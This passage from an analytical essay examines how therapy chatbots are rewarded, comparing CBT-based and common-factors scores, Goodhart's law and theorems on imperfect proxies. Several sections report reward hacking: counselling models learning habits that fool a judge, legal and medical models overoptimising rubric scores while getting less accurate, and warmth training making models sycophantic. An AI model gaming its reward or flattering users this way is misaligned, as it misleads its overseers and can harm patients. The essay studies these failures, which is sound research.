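| Understanding | Grasps what the patient says and implies | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | Is warm, genuine, confident and professional | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Collaboration | Gets the patient to take an active role | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Agenda | Settles which problems to work on | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Feedback | Checks the patient's understanding and reactions | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
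| Pacing | Uses the time well | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Focusing | Works on key thoughts or behaviours | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Strategy for change | Chooses suitable CBT techniques | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Homework | Sets CBT tasks for the coming week | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Guided discovery | Helps patients draw their own conclusions | 0.23 | dropped | dropped |
| Application of CBT techniques | Questions beliefs, sets up behavioural experiments | 0.35 | dropped | dropped |

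If Beck is right about depression, the two dropped skills are probably the ones that matter most, because they cover the work of getting a patient to examine a belief. Of the skills that remain, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration are close to what Bordin called the alliance, and a supporter of common factors would reward all three. A competent therapist of almost any school could score well on agenda, feedback and pacing. That leaves only focusing, strategy for change and homework, a third of the reward, for what is particular to CBT.

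Leaving out marks that experts can't agree on is reasonable, since a reward based on them might be mostly noise. But agreement depends on how easy a skill is to see, not on how much it helps, and anyone can see whether a therapist set homework. There is also little evidence for which skills pass the cut-off, because the two clinicians rated only 23 dialogues in common. Agreement on interpersonal effectiveness was 0.37, just above the cut-off of 0.35, with a margin of error of about 0.33 in either direction. A different 23 dialogues might well have removed that skill from the reward and kept the questioning of beliefs.

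The training nevertheless emphasised CBT more than the list of skills would suggest. The clinicians' marks rose by an average of 0.37 for the three relationship skills and 0.45 for the other six. In a separate comparison, the judge's marks rose from 0.11 to 0.75 for guided discovery and from 0.07 to 0.63 for applying CBT techniques, although neither counted towards the reward. A chatbot may need to learn to question beliefs to score well on strategy for change, or the judge may mark every skill generously in sessions it rates highly overall. Clinicians disagree so much about these two skills that it is hard to check which explanation is right.

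*TherapyGym*'s reward is therefore R1, the reward that follows from the specific-ingredients theory, mixed with a good deal of R2. If the trained chatbot helped patients, supporters of both theories could cite the result as evidence for their view.

### A rival school's scale

A developer who believes that specific ingredients cause benefit must still choose which ones to reward. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) grew out of CBT, but it aims to change how people relate to painful thoughts instead of getting rid of them. Where a CBT therapist might ask the woman for evidence that her friends are sick of her, an ACT therapist might help her notice that she is having this thought, without debating whether it is true, and encourage her to ring a friend anyway because friendship matters to her. A judge using the CTRS and a judge using an ACT scale could give opposite marks to the question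 about evidence.

Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, trained a small model to practise ACT. A language model wrote 100 therapy transcripts, and Tahir marked each on two scales, one for fidelity to ACT and one for the therapist's empathy. Tahir then trained the small model on the best 50. The scales served as a filter rather than a reward, but they still determined which behaviour the model learned. Tahir had considered using a judge's marks as a reward for GRPO, as *TherapyGym* does, but gave up after training failed repeatedly. A smooth reward signal was hard to get, and training needed a lot of computing power.

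The method that worked makes a preferred reply more likely relative to an alternative. Across 150 simulated sessions, the resulting model averaged 29.6 on ACT fidelity, about half a standard deviation above the original model's 26.9. Training the model only to imitate the transcripts lowered its average to 24.8. These figures are for versions that wrote out their reasoning before each reply.

Empathy rose along with fidelity, and its correlations with three of the fidelity subscales were between 0.84 and 0.87. If good ACT comes across as empathic, a developer who rewards technique also rewards much of the relationship, and the choice between T1 and T2 matters less than it seems. But a single language model scored both scales, and Tahir acknowledges that this may have inflated the correlation. Both scores may reflect the same overall rating of each session, in which case the developer would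 be rewarding whatever that model tends to score highly rather than technique or empathy.

### Rewarding how the user feels

A developer who thinks people recover because someone understands them could reward a chatbot for making users feel better. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLVER* with simulated users, each of whom had a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, a language model estimates how the user would feel about it and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation ends after ten turns, or sooner if the user's goal is met or the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 70 gets a reward of 0.70 regardless of what the chatbot said to reach that score.

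The researchers call this reward verifiable because the score comes from fixed reasoning steps rather than a trained reward model. That makes it easier to inspect, but nobody has verified that a real person would feel the same way. The researchers do cite evidence that the score correlates strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychological measure of relationships, so it is a fair candidate for R2.

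Training raised a small model's score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models of mid-2025. The benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, played by the same language model, so a large gain is unsurprising. The changes in the model's behavior are more informative, with praise and deep empathy becoming much more frequent while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. A supporter of specific ingredients could say that the model had learned to leave out the treatment. But the little advice it gave did improve, lowering the simulated users' mood at the start of training and raising it by the end.

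The reward also depended on the simulated user's temperament. In another experiment, the simulated users were more reserved and harder to please, so they accepted 33% of the chatbot's strategies instead of 52%. The reward formula was unchanged, but the model trained on these users scored only 66.4 on the original benchmark and became worse at working out solutions, probably because few conversations got far enough for a suggestion to be welcome. Understanding what theory this reward contains therefore requires reading the instructions for the simulated user.

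*RLVER* rewards a chatbot using an emotion score from a language model that simulates the user's mood, so this is not an outcome reward. The score is closer to an overseer's opinion about which replies are comforting. It also covers only part of what Wampold thinks a patient needs, since a chatbot can earn a high score without offering a credible explanation or suggesting anything healthy to do.

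Another approach is to score several qualities of a reply and add up the scores. Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, trained GPT-2, a small and by then very old language model, with rewards for fluency (weighted 1.1), emotional tone (1.2), relevance (1.1), empathy (0.7) and positive sentiment (0.7). They chose the weights after preliminary experiments and acknowledge that they did not optimise them systematically. No finding about therapy implies that relevance should count for more than empathy.

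The individual parts of the reward also had problems. Software measured relevance by how similar in meaning the reply was to the user's message, so a reply could score well by repeating the message. When a user wrote that an ex kept texting and they didn't know how to respond, the model sometimes answered, "So you're not sure how to respond?" The target for emotional tone was the emotion label on the therapist's line in the training data, which came from the television drama *In Treatment*. Mental health experts had checked the performances for realism, but most of the therapists' lines were labelled "neutral", and the model drifted towards neutrality too. Zhang and Ive defend this as professional restraint but also list it as a limitation.

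### One message, two replies

One of *TherapyGym*'s simulated patients said they felt like a burden, "broken and destined to disappoint". The untrained chatbot replied that the patient was not a burden but human, and that it was there with them. A hypothetical reply in the style of the trained chatbot would ask about one moment this week when the patient felt like a burden, and what had just happened. It would then ask whether the other person would have seen it that way, and suggest writing down such moments until the next conversation.

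The marks below are invented. The CTRS is meant for whole sessions, so using it on single replies is a simplification. Each reward is the sum of three marks divided by 18, the maximum possible sum.

| Skill | Warm reply | Questioning reply |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5 | 3 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 6 | 3 |
| Collaboration | 3 | 4 |
| Relationship reward | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Focusing | 1 | 5 |
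| Strategy for change | 0 | 4 |
| Homework | 0 | 3 |
| Technique reward | 0.06 | 0.67 |

The warm reply wins under the relationship reward and the questioning reply wins under the technique reward.

Adding up all six marks with equal weight favours whichever theory's measure varies more between replies, so it does not keep a developer neutral. Here the questioning reply scores 22 and the warm reply 15, because the questioning reply leads by 11 points on technique and trails by only 4 on the relationship. The warm reply would come out ahead only if the relationship marks counted more than 2.75 times as much as the technique marks.

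*RLVER*'s emotion score could be higher for either reply. A simulated user who wanted to be heard might feel interrogated by the second, while one whose hidden intention was to get practical help might find the first empty.

### Preferences built from principles

Some developers start from principles that most counsellors would accept instead of picking a school. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven. Four are basic requirements: empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three are meant to capture whether a reply is effective. A reply should encourage clients to explore their own thoughts and feelings, support their autonomy and confidence, and suit their readiness to change.

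These three principles come from the client-centred tradition, so the list is less neutral than it looks. A reply can satisfy all seven items without using any CBT technique, and one that firmly challenges a false belief might lose marks for autonomy.

To build a dataset called PsyCoPref, the researchers collected 26,483 messages from people seeking help and had four language models answer each one. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles, and the average became the reply's score. If the scores of two replies to the same message differed by at least one point, the researchers used them as a training pair, with the higher-scoring reply marked as better. This produced about 34,000 pairs.

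Two psychotherapists who checked 200 pairs agreed with the dataset's preferences in 92% and 85% of cases, and with each other in 87%. Reward models trained on the data picked the preferred reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 58% to 87% for three leading general-purpose reward models. These figures are high, but GPT-4o's average scores determined the right answer in each test pair, and the researchers had removed pairs with close scores.

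The theories would favor different replies mainly when the overall scores are close. If one reply earns 5 on the four basic principles and 2 on the other three, while another earns 3 on the basics and 5 on the rest, their averages are 3.71 and 3.86, too close for the pair to enter the data. In most of the remaining pairs, one reply is better all round, and experts can agree on those whichever theory they hold. A reward model trained on these pairs will still score a reply that is warm but aimless, or incisive but cool, even though its training data contains few examples that bear on the choice between them.

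Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the principles should ideally have different weights for different clinical cases. They also point out that the dataset covers only single replies, whereas an alliance develops over many.

### Reward models over a course of therapy

A reply that looks fine on its own can be a mistake in the fifth session if, for instance, it ignores what the patient and therapist agreed in the third. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models can detect such mistakes. It draws on 118 CBT cases of six sessions each. At nearly 13,900 points in these cases, a reward model receives a summary of the therapy so far and the latest turns, and must pick the best next reply.

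The right answer is always the counsellor's reply from the original case. Language models wrote the wrong answers, with instructions to include a subtle flaw based on 21 kinds of bad experience that psychotherapy clients have reported. Three CBT practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

When choosing between two replies, the best of 16 reward models was right 86% of the time. When it had to rank the original reply above four flawed ones, it was right 67% of the time, and most other models did considerably worse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that two-way comparisons overestimate how well reward models are aligned with counsellors. Part of the drop is expected, because a model that is right in each comparison 86% of the time, with unrelated errors, would be right in all four only about 56% of the time. The result still matters for training, because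 an algorithm that samples many replies needs the reward model to rank the best one first.

Of four common prompting methods, only giving the judges reference material about CBT consistently helped. Asking them to reason step by step often made them worse. But the benefit of reference material is little evidence of what helps patients. The judges are scored against the replies of CBT counsellors, some of them from synthetic cases written to CBT guidelines, so knowing more about CBT would raise a judge's score even if Beck's theory of depression were wrong.

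The wrong answers are more useful to someone who doubts CBT, because they rest on what clients disliked or found harmful. Reward models were best at spotting obvious misconduct, such as a therapist who judges or belittles the patient, and worse at spotting replies that would leave a patient with more problems or less hope. In two-way comparisons, six of the stronger models averaged 86% on therapists' misbehaviour and 79% on harmful effects of treatment. A developer would want to avoid those effects under either theory, but they are hard to see in a single reply because they build up over weeks.

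## What happens when a disputed theory's measure is optimised?

Therapists who score higher on competence may get slightly better results, but a chatbot trained to score higher may not. Training favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that doesn't help the patient. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

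Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can fail to advance the goal. The measure can contain noise, it can stop tracking the goal at extreme values, it can correlate with the goal without causing it, and an agent can game it. A wrong theory of benefit leads to the third problem, but the other three can spoil a reward even if the theory is right.

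### Picking the best of sixteen replies

The simplest way to optimise a score is to have a model write several replies and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose the score correlates with benefit at 0.17, the figure that Power and colleagues found for competence, and that scores follow a bell curve. The best of 16 replies will then score, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If a higher score causes more benefit, in a straight line, the expected gain is

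0.17 × 1.77 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations of benefit.

The best of 1,000 replies would score about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, for a gain of 0.55. Writing 60 times as many replies would less than double the gain.

These figures are illustrative. The correlation comes from whole treatments by human therapists, and its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.26. Across that interval, the gain from 16 replies would range from 0.12 to 0.46 standard deviations. A single reply also affects a patient far less than a course of therapy does, so if benefit varies little among replies, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations could be a tiny amount of actual relief.

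A developer who took the score at face value would expect 1.77 and get 0.30, because the winning reply scored highest partly by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since anyone who knows the correlation can discount the score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that it is ordinary error and not what the law is about. For a developer choosing a reward, this kind of noise makes the gain smaller than expected but does no harm. With a correlation of 0.17, the higher-scoring of two replies is the more helpful one only about 55% of the time, but more selection still brings more benefit.

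Rare, large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose one reply in 500 is worthless but gets full marks from the judge. A batch of 16 contains such a reply about 3% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 86% of the time, so a developer who picks the top-scoring reply is more likely to get a worthless one from the larger batch.

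The bell-curve picture fits real reward models fairly well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model as a stand-in for true preferences, had it label up to 300,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. The gain from optimising the small models grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled pairs and K measures how far the policy has moved from the original. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Going from a thousand labelled pairs to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. Collecting more labels from CBT clinicians would not make their theory any more likely to be true.

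### When the score does not cause the benefit

Suppose a therapist's competence makes no difference to patients, and competence ratings correlate with recovery at 0.17 only because easy patients make their therapists look skilful and also recover faster. A researcher could still use the ratings to predict who will recover.

The chatbot's 16 replies, however, all go to the same patient. Her temperament is fixed, so the best-scoring reply helps her no more than the others, and the expected gain is zero instead of 0.30. Manheim and Garrabrant note more generally that two quantities with a shared cause are uncorrelated once that cause is held constant. A developer can't tell from a study that compares different patients which of these two gains to expect.

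The third factor can also be a feature of the reply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which first measured these effects systematically in language models, gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimising for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

Improvement can also raise the measure rather than result from it, as may happen with the alliance. If so, a chatbot could learn to win high alliance ratings, for instance by prompting users to thank it, without users improving any more. Each side of the dispute can therefore explain away the other's correlation. Supporters of T2 would expect little benefit from training on technique, as would supporters of T1 from training on warmth. A reward based on the wrong theory could still help by accident, but it could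 also displace whatever actually helps.

### Too much of a good thing

Suppose instead that T1 is right and questioning beliefs does help. A patient may find one question about the evidence useful but feel cross-examined by ten in a row. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this problem. The relation between questioning and benefit may have been curved all along but looked linear in the range people had observed, or it may change abruptly at some point, as when the patient closes the app.

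For the curved version, suppose that raising the score by x standard deviations brings a benefit of 0.17x and a harm of 0.05x². The 0.05 is invented. The table shows the change in benefit under this assumption and the two earlier ones.

| Rise in score (standard deviations) | Score causes benefit | Third factor causes both | Score causes benefit, with growing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.12 |
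| 1.7 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3.4 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5.0 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.40 |

With growing harm, the benefit peaks at a rise of 1.7, and beyond 3.4 the patient would have been better off with the untrained chatbot. Research on human therapists would probably not detect this curve, because few therapists are far from the average and the harm at one standard deviation is only 0.05. A trial would need about 6,300 patients in each group to detect a difference that small, by the formula given earlier.

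Training can also go much further than selection. A developer would need around two million attempts to find a reply five standard deviations above average by selection alone. Training reaches that level by making rare replies common and then building on them.

### Gaming the judge

Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effect" for cases where someone rewards an agent according to a measure and the agent finds an unforeseen way to raise it. In the story behind the name, officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A language model can exploit a measure without planning to, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, whether or not anyone intended it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately and warns that its results might not hold for more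 capable ones.

Reward hacking has already appeared in counselling. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that adds penalties for bad habits during training. One, added at step 5, penalised telling people what they were "onto" before they had agreed to the insight. Others penalised burying a simple question in hypotheticals and metaphors, and giving long explanations of the clinical reason for a suggested exercise.

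These habits superficially resemble what the theories recommend. Handing a patient an insight looks like guided discovery, but the patient hasn't done the thinking. Explaining an exercise at length looks like the credible rationale that Wampold thinks every patient needs. A judge that checks for signs of guided discovery or a credible rationale could reward these habits by mistake.

In law, training can make a model much less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal model on 320 questions before and after training. The trained model used more citations and legal jargon and wrote 86 more words per answer. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes.

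### Theorems on imperfect rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that optimising an incomplete reward can eventually do more harm than good. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The reward increases with some of these attributes and omits at least one. The theorem also requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Optimising the reward then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whatever the starting point or the algorithm.

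Suppose a conversation has room for 12 remarks. The chatbot uses t of them for technique and w for showing understanding, and the benefit is √t + √w. Before training, the chatbot makes one technical remark and 11 understanding ones, for a benefit of 1 + 3.32 = 4.32. If the developer rewards only technique, the benefit first rises to 4.90, with six remarks of each kind, and then falls to 3.46, when all 12 are technical. That is worse than no training, but the damage is limited because w can't go below zero. The unlimited damage in the theorem would require a chatbot that can do worse than omit understanding, for example by treating the patient with contempt.

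Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a correlation instead. They assume that the proxy and the true reward correlate at r > 0 over the behaviour of some original policy, and that the new policy never does anything the original would never do. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the original policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

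Here χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the original's. It is zero if the two are identical, and large if the new policy often does what the original did rarely.

For the best of 16 replies and a correlation of 0.17, the proxy gain is 1.77 and χ² is about 7.26. This puts the bound at −5.2, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large loss. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.76 to guarantee any gain. The earlier gain of 0.30 depended on also assuming that the straight-line relationship holds among the top-scoring replies. The correlation alone is little guide to those replies, because it mostly reflects ordinary ones.

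In five simulated tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues optimised a proxy that correlated with the true reward, without restraint. Each time, the true reward ended up lower than under the original policy. In one task, a system gave insulin to simulated diabetic patients. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the true reward, which reflected the patients' health, fell from −73,000 to −599,000.

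Rewarding what a theory says causes benefit can do harm even if the theory is correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) demonstrates this with a three-state example, adapted here to therapy with invented numbers. A day of hard therapeutic work is worth −1 to the patient and leads to a day of recovery worth 20. About 100 ordinary days worth nothing then pass before the cycle can repeat, so the cycle averages about 0.19 a day. Suppose the developer, knowing correctly that the work leads to recovery, rewards each day of it with +1 instead of −1. The chatbot then earns about 0.21 a day for completing the cycle, but 1 a day for keeping the patient at work forever. That is the worst possible result for the patient, who loses 1 every day.

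The proof covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the valuable states are hard to revisit and the useful but unpleasant ones are easy to stay in. The reward in *TherapyGym* covers one dialogue at a time, so it doesn't directly encourage the chatbot to prolong therapy, but a reward added up over months could. A reward model that learns from experts' choices can unintentionally have the same flaw, because clinicians prefer replies they expect to help later, and a common training method treats that expectation as if it were the benefit itself.

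### What happened in recent experiments

The experiments closest to rewarding a therapy scale come from medicine, where developers have a judge check replies against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge's errors in applying the rubric from important omissions in the rubric itself.

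A weak judge gave more undeserved credit as training went on. In medicine, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly credited early in training, and 65% later. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a required claim.

A better judge did not solve the second problem. The three strong models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, and very little of it penalised faults.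 The CTRS is also mostly a list of things a therapist should do.

How the criteria are combined also affects the result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on a weighted sum of medical criteria. The model's score on rubrics of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for whether it got the key decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a sum, points for easy advice can offset a missed emergency. When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that each group counted only if the model met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of the drop. *TherapyGym*'s reward is also a sum, so a chatbot can make up for poor focus by setting homework.

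The damage may appear only after a period of real improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, graded a medical model every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, so a developer who saw only the training score would have seen no sign of the decline.

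Optimisation doesn't always end this badly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the proxy was not matched by a true gain, but true quality levelled off instead of collapsing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges nearly always preferred the trained model's creative writing to the untrained model's. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why no single curve fits every case. A proxy that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Harm comes from errors that favour particular behaviour, because optimisation then makes that behaviour more common.

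Most of these experiments concern rewards for content, which are closer to R1, but training for warmth has its own side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that it also makes models more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked for replies to be made warmer with reassurance and validation while keeping every factual detail the same, so they had not asked for the loss of reliability.

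All this evidence has a gap when applied to the dispute over therapy, because the rubric experiments define "true" quality as the opinion of a stronger judge or a better set of criteria, and nobody measured whether patients recovered. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. A disputed theory adds another error, the difference between what the theory values and what helps. If the training judge and the stronger judge both score responses on the theory that questioning thoughts cures depression, and the theory is wrong, their scores will rise together and the experiment will look like a success.

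### When a partly wrong theory is still worth rewarding

Laidlaw and colleagues cite an earlier result that a proxy is safe under unlimited optimisation only if it is equivalent to the true reward, apart from its scale. Nobody has such a proxy for therapy, so any reward a developer uses will be partly wrong. One could object that the developer might therefore as well use the best theory available.

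The objection is strongest when the chatbot starts out with too little of something useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding an incomplete set of attributes helps at first if the set includes those that matter most at the starting point and the system doesn't waste resources. In the example of the 12 remarks, the untrained chatbot makes only one technical remark, so swapping an understanding remark for a second technical one increases the benefit. Further swaps stop helping at six of each, and the reward should then change. The untrained chatbot in *TherapyGym* was likewise much weaker at choosing CBT techniques than at interpersonal effectiveness. If technique matters at all, the early part of that training could well have helped, even if T1 is only partly true.

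The case is weaker when the only evidence for the theory is a correlation that a third factor could explain, when the reward omits something that can go badly wrong, such as the handling of a crisis, or when nobody would notice the harm. It also weakens as optimisation continues. Return to the benefit of 0.17x and the harm of 0.05x², and suppose the developer has a credence of 50% that the score causes any benefit. If it doesn't, the harm remains, because the chatbot still bombards people with questions. The expected gain is then

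0.5 × 0.17x − 0.05x² = 0.085x − 0.05x².

The average gain peaks at only about 0.04, when the measure has risen by 0.85 standard deviations. A developer who was certain of the theory would aim for twice that rise, 1.7, where the average gain is zero. Stopping early would also preserve some of the variety in the chatbot's replies, which researchers would need to test the theory later.

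## What happened when therapists and medicines were judged by a disputed mechanism?

Some experiments on therapists and medicines measured whether patients recovered, which the experiments on language models did not. In each case below, someone adopted a target because a theory implied that reaching it would help patients. These cases are loose precedents for a chatbot, because a year of training changes a therapist less than optimisation can change a language model, and a drug does not adapt to the way doctors measure it.

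### A year of training to follow a manual

The Vanderbilt II project trained 16 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists in time-limited dynamic psychotherapy (TLDP), in which the therapist looks for a harmful pattern that recurs in the patient's relationships, including the one with the therapist. Each therapist treated two patients in the usual way, a third during about a year of weekly training, and then two more following the TLDP manual, for a total of 80 cases.

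Henry, Strupp and colleagues (1993), in *Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, found that the therapists learned to follow the manual. They asked more open questions and spent more time on patients' feelings and on the relationship between therapist and patient. But some aspects of how they interacted with patients got worse, which nobody had intended. They had more negative exchanges with patients, including mixed messages such as help that contained a criticism.

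In a companion paper, Henry, Schacht and colleagues (1993) reported that the average score for adherence to TLDP rose from 113 to 153, or 1.85 standard deviations. Most of the rise came from therapists taught by one of the two trainers, who set them specific tasks and told them exactly what they had done well. These therapists' average rose from 113 to 181, while the other trainer's therapists went from 113 to 125.

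The four therapists who were most self-critical and controlling towards themselves followed the manual most closely. Mixed messages became more frequent among these four and among five others who tended to reject or neglect themselves, but not among the seven who treated themselves more kindly. The researchers suggest that the qualities that make some therapists good at following a protocol may also cause other problems.

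This result calls for caution. The project had no comparison group of untrained therapists. The therapists also became more active after training, and mixed messages did not increase as a share of what the whole group said. The difference between kinder and harsher therapists remained after adjusting for adherence, so adherence itself may not be the cause.

It is also unclear whether the change hurt patients. *Patient and Therapist Introject, Interpersonal Process, and Differential Psychotherapy Outcome* (Henry, Schacht and Strupp, 1990) reported that patients blamed themselves more when their therapists made more statements that were subtly hostile and controlling. But when Critchfield, Henry and colleagues (2007) compared three groups of eight patients to look for similar links with outcome in CBT for anxiety, the results went against their expectations.

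*The Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Bein, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) found that patients treated after the training were no better off at the end of therapy than the same therapists' earlier patients. One measure, of dependence on other people, was consistent with better results a year later. The researchers also reviewed the 32 cases treated after training and concluded that most of the therapists had not reached basic competence in TLDP. Someone who believes in specific ingredients can therefore argue that the project never gave the technique a fair test. This is hardly reassuring for a developer, because the adherence score had risen by almost two standard deviations even though most of the therapists had not become competent.

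### Pressing a technique on a patient who objects

*Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues, 1996) studied 30 depressed patients and counted how often their therapists connected thoughts with moods, as in "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed." Such connections are central to Beck's theory. Patients whose therapists made them more often were more depressed at the end of treatment on one of three measures (a correlation of 0.44). Patients who had a better alliance with their therapist were less depressed on the same measure (−0.59). After the researchers controlled for alliance, the link between the technique and depression was no longer significant.

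To find out what had happened, the researchers read the sessions in which therapists used this technique most. In nine of them the alliance was poor, and in eight of those nine the patient disputed that distorted thoughts were the problem or was reluctant to work on them. One woman had seen her husband driving with another woman and wanted to talk about how much it hurt. The therapist kept returning to the thoughts behind her feelings, even after she objected. In six other sessions, therapists used the technique just as heavily with patients who took part willingly, and in five of those the therapist also worked on what the patient could do about the situation.

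The study had only 30 patients, so the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.70, and this was one of 18 correlations the researchers tested. All the patients saw one of four therapists, none of whom had previous training in cognitive therapy. Castonguay and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about cause, and their reading of the sessions suggests that therapists pressed harder because things were already going badly. The alliance result is also uncertain, because the researchers measured the alliance between the fourth and seventh sessions, when patients may already have been improving. Other researchers who measured it in the second session, with the same group of patients, did not get the same result.

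So this is weak evidence that the technique harms people, but it shows how a therapist can use a recommended technique often while ignoring the patient. Those eight sessions would have scored highly under a reward that counted links between thoughts and moods, although they would probably have lost marks for collaboration on the CTRS. Castonguay, Schut and colleagues (2004), in *Integrative Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, later tested a version of cognitive therapy that keeps the techniques and adds procedures for repairing a strained alliance.

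### Pass marks for therapists

Training courses still grade therapists on technique. In England, the public service NHS Talking Therapies employs CBT therapists from accredited courses. Assessors on these courses commonly mark recorded sessions on the same 12-item scale as in the Stockholm study, with the same pass mark of 36 out of 72. In the United States, the Academy of Cognitive and Behavioral Therapies has asked applicants for certification to score at least 40 out of 66 on the CTRS.

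The case for such requirements depends only partly on Beck being right. A health service that wants the results CBT achieved in trials has reason to deliver the same treatment, even if nobody knows which part of it works. A patient who agrees to CBT has a right to receive it. And a trainee can learn what to practise from an assessor's marks on 12 separate skills, but not from a patient's questionnaire score.

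A pass mark also gives trainees little reason to sacrifice other things for a higher score, because a trainee who reaches 36 gains little by reaching 60. *TherapyGym*'s reward, by contrast, keeps rising until every skill gets full marks. A passing score can still overstate a trainee's usual performance. If a trainee may choose which of ten sessions to submit, and session scores follow a bell curve, the best one will score about 1.5 standard deviations above that trainee's average.

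The Stockholm study found no link between therapists' competence and patients' recovery, which counts against these requirements. But it does not show whether patients do worse with therapists far below the pass mark, and the case for a minimum standard depends on that.

### When a measurement can stand in for the outcome

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a trial in place of the outcome patients care about, as when they measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. The trial can then be smaller and shorter, so patients may get a good drug sooner. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice worked out when this is safe. Call the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T. His criteria are usually given as four conditions:

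- The treatment changes S.
- The treatment changes T.
- S predicts T.
- Among patients with the same S, the treatment makes no further difference to T. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The last condition means that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. Suppose 5% of heart patients with many irregular beats die within a year, but only 2% of those with few. If a drug moves 80% of patients from the first group to the second and does nothing else, deaths should fall from 5% to 2.6%. If the drug also kills 6% of patients in some other way, deaths will rise to about 8.6%, even though it suppressed the irregular beats as intended.

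For a therapy chatbot, Z could be a round of training, S the CTRS score and T the patient's depression three months later. The last condition would then require two chatbots with the same CTRS score to leave patients equally depressed, even if one earned its score by setting homework and the other by understanding people.

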